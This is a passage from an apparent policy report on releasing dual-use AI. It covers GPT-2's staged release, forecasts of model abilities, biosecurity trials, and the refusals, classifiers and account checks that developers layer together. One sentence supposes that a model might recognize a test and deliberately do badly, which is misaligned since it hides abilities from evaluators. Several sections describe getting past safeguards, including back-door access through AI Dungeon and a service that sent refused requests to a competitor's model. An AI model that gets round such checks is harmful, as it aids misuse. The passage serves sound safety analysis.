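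Cornell also asked people to score the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model. But the delay may have protected less than it seemed to, because the 355-million version scored almost as high and anyone could have downloaded it in May.

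The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. They showed that this was possible, but not that any group was doing it or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its best detector identified about 95 percent of the full model's text, and OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9 percent or more. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector classifies both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag only 990 human posts, and about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written.

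Text from larger models was also harder to classify, and fine-tuning made detection less accurate. OpenAI still published its detector, knowing this would help people learn to evade detection. The company recommended combining software with human judgment and information about the account that posted the text.

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had not seen them write code or instructions for doing so. OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat. The finding is reassuring about the smaller versions, but it can't show much about the full model, which was not yet public, or about capable governments, which don't plan their operations on open forums.

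In February OpenAI named writing assistants, dialogue, translation and speech recognition as likely benefits of GPT-2. By July a developer had used it for something useful that OpenAI had not listed, a tool called Deep TabNine that completes lines of computer code. This use was harmless, but a harmful one could have appeared in the same way within months.

### Coordination with other developers

The coordination problem that Brundage describes came up quickly with GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI found these conversations awkward because they meant talking frankly about unreleased systems, and it often didn't know whom to call at another organization.

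Several developers did limit their releases. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released GROVER, a similar model that writes news articles, in stages, first to researchers and then to the public. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against publishing the large version of its GPT-2-based conversation system, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

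Brundage reports that OpenAI began to urge developers to notify one another before publishing such systems. Two laboratories about to release similar models could then compare test results and warn the people who will have to deal with the consequences, though neither would be obliged to wait. Solaiman and colleagues asked more modestly for better communication channels between laboratories. OpenAI also started a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group of companies and research organizations.

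GROVER's makers had their own reason to release the model eventually. They found that the model was the best detector of the articles it generated, so withholding it would also withhold a defense. This weakens the case for long delays, at least when the same model is good at both producing a harm and detecting it.

### Criticisms and replies

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. GPT-2 drifted off topic, repeated itself and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts produced reasonable text. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine *The Gradient* that society had coped with Photoshop because everyone knew photographs could be altered, and that people would learn to distrust machine-written text in the same way if they could see it for themselves.

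OpenAI replied that the danger came from cost and volume, and that a spammer can throw away bad samples. The Cornell results support this on credibility. But people were already writing disinformation cheaply by hand, and none of the tests measured how much GPT-2 would save them. On the evidence of 2019, the critics were probably right about GPT-2. OpenAI's stronger argument was about GPT-2's successors. The company wanted developers to practice making decisions about publishing before a mistake would be serious, and it said from the start that the field would eventually have to face them.

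Critics also said that withholding the model was pointless because others could build it. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and it claimed only that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and allow time for discussion. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so the full-size model was effectively secret for about six months. After that, the delay was useful mainly as practice for future releases, and OpenAI said it kept its own version back until November to give the community a complete test case of a staged release.

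The objection about open science is harder to answer. Researchers check each other's work by rerunning it, and someone without the full model could not test OpenAI's claims about it or look for biases the company had missed. OpenAI gave its partners access and published hundreds of thousands of samples, but it chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by researchers at Stanford, notes that under such an arrangement outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early. Such a board would probably also uncover more uses, since a company tends to pick testers who share its idea of what the model is for.

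Brundage reports that the public website Talk to Transformer was running the full model less than an hour after OpenAI published it. Anyone with a browser could then use it without programming. A laboratory can spread its releases over nine months, but once it publishes a model, the public may have easy access to it the same day.

### How open-weight developers decide now

With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI stopped publishing the parameters of its main language models and sold access to them instead. Other companies continued to release open-weight models, but few copied GPT-2's schedule of releasing progressively larger versions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a different kind of staged release. In 2022, the image company Stability AI let people use its Stable Diffusion model online and planned to publish the parameters later, but the parameters leaked after 12 days. Staged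 release gives a developer more time only if it can keep the unreleased version secure.

By 2025 some developers had replaced the release schedule with a risk threshold. In February of that year Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, issued a framework that said it would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. It promised not to release a model it rated as high-risk until it had reduced the risk. This rule is more definite than OpenAI's judgments in 2019, but Meta still sets the threshold and judges the test results itself.

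OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a well-documented example of misuse testing. OpenAI published the models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025 after postponing them for more safety tests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals, so they offer limited protection. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to do what a well-resourced attacker would do, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it a web browser. They separately trained it to solve hacking puzzles.

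Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. It was slightly better at some biology tasks than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to change much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The 2025 test was more demanding than most of those on GPT-2. OpenAI ran it before anyone outside the company could download the model, and looked for the worst harm a skilled person could do with it. The Middlebury team tried something similar with propaganda in 2019, but the smaller versions of GPT-2 were already public by then. The 2025 test covered only two fields, though, so it could not have found misuse in fraud or harassment. As face-swapped pornography shows, the first serious harm may come from a field the testers did not choose.

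The comparison with existing models also has a weakness. OpenAI used the same reasoning in May 2019, when it released the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 partly because others could already build a similar model. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer follows it, each can publish something slightly more capable than the last without anyone having to decide whether the total increase is acceptable.

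## Forecasts of language-model abilities compared with what happened

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI chose to test it for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. A developer could make that choice earlier and more confidently if it knew, before training a model, what the model would be able to do. Researchers predict a model's average error well, and they have had moderate success forecasting test results by extending past trends. But particular abilities have surprised them, including one in virology that arrived about five years before most experts expected it.

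### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

When developers train a language model, they track its loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe how reliably the loss falls when developers increase a model's size, its training data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in its training) in the right proportions. The curve is a power law:

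L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training smaller models. Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage, which would be about 11 percent if b were 0.05. The pattern holds over several orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate the average error of a model that will cost millions of dollars from models that cost far less.

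Particular abilities did not follow such a curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion version was correct 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion version 80 percent. Gopher, a language model from Google's DeepMind, showed a similar jump on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the 280-billion version scored 60 percent.

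Both patterns can hold at once because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one in every 100,000 words a model has to predict is the answer to a sum. If the model raises the probability it gives the right answers from 10 to 90 percent, its average loss falls by about 0.00002, too little to notice in a total of, say, 2. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day.

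They also argue that this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities encourages companies to build and release models quickly. Predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment, because lower loss usually means better performance on many tasks, and a company can profit from that without knowing which tasks will improve. The company may then release the model before anyone knows most of what the model can do.

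To show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program built for this purpose. When the prompts mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the model for this task, but anyone could get these biased predictions by typing the right prompt, and the researchers discovered this only because they tested for it.

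### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps in ability might come from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when only fully correct answers get credit, scores can jump sharply while the probability of each correct token (the word or part of a word a model predicts at each step) rises smoothly.

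If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy on single tokens rises by 19 percentage points and accuracy on whole answers by almost 80. A researcher who recorded only accuracy on whole answers would think the ability had appeared suddenly, but could have anticipated it by recording accuracy on single tokens.

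Part of GPT-3's jump in addition arises because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If we assume the model gets each of three digits right or wrong independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent on whole answers correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 percent on single digits. The improvement is still steep, but it starts well above zero. This scoring effect can't explain Gopher's jump on MMLU, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter.

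*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, finds that smoother measures remove some but not all of the jumps. For instance, when researchers train the same kind of model several times from different random starting points, the models can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. The average over many runs may then rise gradually with scale, though the result of any one run is hard to predict.

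The formula also takes *p* as given, so it doesn't explain why a model gets better at addition at one size and at programming at another. A developer can track *p* only for tasks it has a test for, which leaves out uses nobody has thought of.

The dispute now matters less for governance than it seemed to in 2023. A program with one wrong line often won't run, so a person who wants working code, for good or bad purposes, gets little from a model that is right on 80 percent of tokens and a great deal from one that is right on 99 percent. A model can therefore become useful suddenly even if its underlying skill grows slowly. Following Schaeffer's argument, evaluators could get earlier warnings by giving partial credit on dangerous tasks and watching how the scores change from smaller models to larger ones.

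### What experts expected in virology

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. It also asked 22 superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. One question was when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong.

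*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median forecast for when a language model would match the top team was after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute thought models had probably also passed a second milestone, on long written answers about biological threats.

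Participants underestimated both the AI of the time and its future progress. Much of their error concerned models that already existed or were about to appear, because AI reached the virology milestone within months of the survey. A developer can correct errors about existing models by running the test sooner, which takes no forecasting skill.

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent for 2028, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists. By the experts' own figures, then, the risk was five times what they had thought. But an expert who expected the milestone in the 2030s might take its early arrival as a sign that AI was advancing faster in general, and part of the increase would then come from other abilities. The estimates are also nearly impossible to check, because even at 1.5 percent a year, there is an 86 percent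 chance of ten years without such an epidemic.

Doing well on a written test is also different from working in a laboratory. Active Site, a research organization, ran a randomized trial to measure how much mid-2025 language models helped people with laboratory work. In the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped people less than the forecasters had expected.

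The forecasters were therefore too cautious about how well models would do on the written test and probably too pessimistic about what those results would mean in practice. A regulator who relied only on the Virology Capabilities Test would have had an early warning, but might have overestimated how close an untrained person was to making a virus. The trial is better evidence of what an untrained person could do, though it applies only to the models of mid-2025. Forecasters thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would double.

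### Extending the trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. It measures difficulty, and the AI system may finish much faster than the expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they need, and then fits a curve to each AI system's results. The curve can be written as:

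P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *k* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete eight-hour tasks 20 percent of the time, and it would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of half an hour or less.

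The curve can be used to estimate how often a model will succeed, but not which tasks it will succeed on. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. An earlier set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so the choice of tasks alone changed that figure by about a fifth. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. These differences matter a lot over a year or two. The table shows what each rate implies for a model that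 starts with a five-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 18 hours | 66 hours |
| 131 days | 34 hours | about 240 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | about 510 hours |

On January 14, 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a forecast for the end of the year. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

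*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks to its set in November, and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is well above Cotra's January median, at about the top of the January range, and far below the revised guess. The comparison is rough because the forecasts were about tasks like those in the older set. Still, it suggests that one striking result can lead a forecaster to overcorrect, particularly when the measurement is poor. METR had warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

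The research group Epoch AI examined four measures of progress in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, compared with a steady trend since 2023. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who extended the existing trend before these models appeared would have missed the change.

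Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans can affect the horizons much more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about those estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability is growing steadily.

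### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Ordinary work is often vaguer, so forecasts based on these tasks may exaggerate what AI can do in such work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about tasks inside those companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports that the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

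Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index, met the standard it expects of employees.

METR's November update added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came close and models from a year earlier fell clearly short. METR has too few such tasks to fit a reliable trend yet.

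The gap between test tasks and ordinary work affects some kinds of misuse more than others. A hacker can tell immediately whether an attack has worked, so hacking resembles the tasks on which AI has improved fastest. A fraudster who has to keep one victim's trust for months gets no such immediate feedback. METR's trend is therefore probably a better guide to AI's hacking ability than to its ability to carry out long personal frauds. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its hacking ability.

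### What tests of a finished model miss

A developer that can't forecast an ability can still train the model and test for it, but the result depends on how the tester sets the model up. Before METR measures a model's time horizon, it connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It tries the model on a few practice tasks and changes the set-up to remove failures with trivial causes. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. A tester who skipped this work could easily miss an ability the model has. After release, users keep improving their prompts and tools, so the model can do more even though its parameters haven't changed.

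Users can also try many times. Suppose each attempt by a model has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a working attack on a piece of software. A tester who runs the model six times, as METR does for each task, has about a three in four chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one working attack, and can find it by testing each result. Repetition helps much less in biology, where each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work.

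Fine-tuning can add abilities the tester never saw, which is why OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous before it published the model. Fine-tuning a model for a narrow product also doesn't reliably remove its other abilities. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues describe this as back-door access to everything GPT-3 could do. A regulator who had tested AI Dungeon only as a game would have missed most of those abilities.

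A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that produces a working attack in a test clearly has the ability. Before concluding from a failure that a model lacks it, the tester has to rule out a bad prompt, a missing tool, too few attempts, and the possibility that the model recognized the test and deliberately did badly.

### Which harmful use comes first

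A trend in time horizons averages results over many tasks, so surprises on single tasks partly cancel out. The first serious misuse of a model is a single event that depends on people as well as the model. Someone has to want to cause that particular harm, think of using AI for it, and have whatever else it requires. The experts at the Oxford misuse workshop could not have learned from better data on image generation that Reddit users wanted to make face-swapped pornography.

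Forecasters also have to identify an ability before they can predict when models will have it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about thirteen possible abilities, all related to biological risk, so even perfect answers would have provided no information about fraud or harassment.

The overall trend is still useful for planning. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so last year's safety tests were run on models far weaker than current ones. Developers and regulators can schedule new tests based on the expected pace of progress and start work on defenses against an ability before it appears.

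The experts in the virology study thought some of those defenses would work well. They put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent, close to the original 0.3, if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates are as hard to check as the others, and the protections against jailbreaking depend on developers keeping their models' parameters private. Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on that, or on a correct forecast of when models would gain the ability.

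## A drug-discovery model and general chatbots: two kinds of dual use

The experts in the virology study hoped that protections against jailbreaking would help. A general language model needs these protections because anyone can ask it anything. The developer of a narrow system has simpler options, even if the system could help someone make a weapon. A drug-design program from 2022 and the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 show the difference.

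### A model that designed molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a generative model to search for new drugs. The model generated molecules, and a scoring program rated them higher if they were likely to treat a disease and lower if they were likely to be toxic. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on chemical and biological threats, the company's researchers tried rewarding toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

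Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) published the experiment as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* and left out the operational details. They admitted that they had never thought about misuse in all their years of designing drugs with computers, but the harmful use was easy to foresee once somebody asked.

Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the experiment doesn't establish that they are toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for finding cancer drugs, therefore treats it as evidence of how easily someone could redirect such a model. An attacker would also have to make the molecules, which takes a chemist, a laboratory and ingredients whose sale many governments monitor.

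Urbina and colleagues recommended that developers offer models like theirs through an online service with a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, and share code and data only on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting suspected misuse and more ethics training for science students. Restricting access does little harm in this case because few people need a drug-design model, and most of them work for a company or university that can vouch for them.

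### What developers concluded about chatbots

A general language model learns biology, along with everything else, from the papers, textbooks and online discussions in its training data. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which were stricter than those for any of its earlier models. Its policy requires these protections once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or if the company can't yet show that the model is well below that level. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop a weapon, though it had not determined that the model had reached that level.

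Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year, Claude went from below expert level on the Virology Capabilities Test to well above it. In a separate trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Opus 4 and found fewer critical errors in them. But writing a plan is far from producing a virus, and a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory found no benefit from Claude. That pilot had only eight participants, all of whom did well, so it had little chance of detecting a benefit.

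OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned in June that the company expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with some relevant training. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run programs, as its first High model in biology. Like Anthropic, OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

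### The evidence that the added risk was small

The Active Site trial, which surprised most forecasters, is the best evidence that the models of 2025 added little risk. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

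Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference, but a very large benefit is unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

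A serious weakness of the trial is that so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. On the other hand, the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

The result may also be going out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 had materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others may have failed because of wrong advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

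By then Anthropic was worried about more than novices. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research, and that models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It outperformed specialized protein models without being trained for the task. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available elsewhere. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about that claim, because an expert can recognize bad advice and ask better questions than a novice.

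### Why the two need different controls

| | Drug-design model of 2022 | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The company and anyone it gives access | Almost anyone with an internet connection |
| Expertise needed to misuse it | Enough chemistry and programming to run and change the model | Enough to describe the goal and judge the answer |
| Harmful uses to foresee | Mainly one, the design of toxic molecules | Many, in fields with little in common |
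| Controls that fit | Vetted users, or training without dangerous data | Refusals, filters and checks on users |

A developer who knows the one misuse to prevent can sometimes leave the data that enables it out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, did this with Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA, by excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The exclusion has little effect on people who use Evo 2 to study bacteria or human genes, but anyone who downloads the model can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning it.

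This method is less dependable for a general model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that a language model trained without text related to biological weapons kept its other abilities but could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt. Claude's success with the gene-therapy virus also came from general reasoning about biology, which no developer would want to remove.

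Restricting a chatbot to vetted users would stop some misuse, but it would also take the chatbot away from students, programmers and novelists who use it for things unrelated to biology. Developers therefore try to block some uses and allow the rest, but they can do this only while the model stays on their own computers.

### How refusals, filters and user checks work together

Developers first train the model itself to refuse some requests. OpenAI trains its models to decline openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones, such as questions about virology experiments, by explaining the science in general terms without detailed steps or troubleshooting advice.

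A clever prompt may get past this training, so a separate AI system called a classifier checks the model's inputs and outputs. To build one, Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and block, generates examples of both, and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. When the classifier on Fable 5 blocks a question about biology, a weaker model usually answers it.

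Checks on users can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. OpenAI sends suspicious activity to automated systems and then to human reviewers, who can suspend the account or, in extreme cases, inform the police. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company also trained this model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Checks can also allow developers to loosen the rules for people with a good reason to ask. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to some of the company's models with more permissive biology filters.

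An example with invented numbers shows why developers need all three. Suppose the model wrongly answers one harmful request in 20, and the classifier misses one in 50 of those answers. If the two failures are independent, one harmful request in 1,000 succeeds. Someone who can try 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. If reviewers close the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2 percent. But the failures may not be independent, since a trick that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. A banned user may also open another account.

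### What the safeguards cost and what they miss

The first filters were narrow and had little effect on users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early version of Anthropic's system on 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by AI. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They increased Claude's refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but running Claude with them took about 24 percent more computing.

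A failure rate of 4.4 percent is still high when the weapon could start an epidemic. An OpenAI official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) said the company needed "near perfection", with human reviewers who could act quickly on anything the automatic systems missed.

Fable 5's filters were much broader and blocked far more harmless questions. Anthropic reported that they diverted requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that average covers all users and topics. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Its August update cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 percent in testing, so by Anthropic's own later standard, most of the biology requests diverted by the first version were safe to answer. The update did little for professional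 biologists, because Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. In one, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. In another, the filters limited a bird-flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But a third user had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference. Anthropic had designed the classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, so it did not cover professionals' research on new compounds.

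The blocked grant application had come through a service that gave scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The service's developer set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. One company's safeguards may therefore do little more than move a determined user to another company, which is the coordination problem OpenAI faced with GPT-2.

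None of the five cases proves that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that all the pathogens were existing public health threats, which scientists have good reasons to study. He said researchers might evade the restrictions simply because they want the best tools. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for detecting and disclosing the cases, but pointed out that no US government policy requires developers to check their models for such risks.

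These cases persuaded Anthropic that a classifier can't reliably detect an expert's intent, because the same question may help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to limit them to trusted users. Urbina and colleagues had proposed much the same for drug-design models. For a general model, though, the restriction can apply to biology alone, so everyone else can still use the model for other things.

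### Specialized models that are becoming broad

Specialized biology models are also gaining more uses. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 in December 2025. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), it combines protein-design abilities that previously needed several separate models. Its developers have more possible misuses to consider than developers of a single-function tool, and they can't as easily remove the data behind one ability without weakening the others.

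General models can also operate the specialized ones. Anthropic gave a set of protein-design tools to Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and had it work without human help. It chose the tools, ran them and recovered from errors, and it matched or beat skilled human operators. Nine of the 14 proteins it worked on yielded strong candidates for drug design. In 2022, someone who wanted to misuse a drug-design model had to know how to run it. An agent that can do this work removes much of the need for that skill, so developers of specialized tools now have to consider users who couldn't have operated them on their own.

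OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind combines the two kinds of model. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) describes it as a large language model trained on common biology workflows, so it is broad within biology. Its natural audience is much smaller than a chatbot's, which makes vetting practical again. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to sponsor access for trusted developers who work on defenses such as early outbreak detection.

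## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: restricting a general model because of one ability

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking. The restriction also kept the public from using it to write software, analyze documents and help with research. Two months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits only in biology, leaving the rest of the model open to everyone.

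### Project Glasswing

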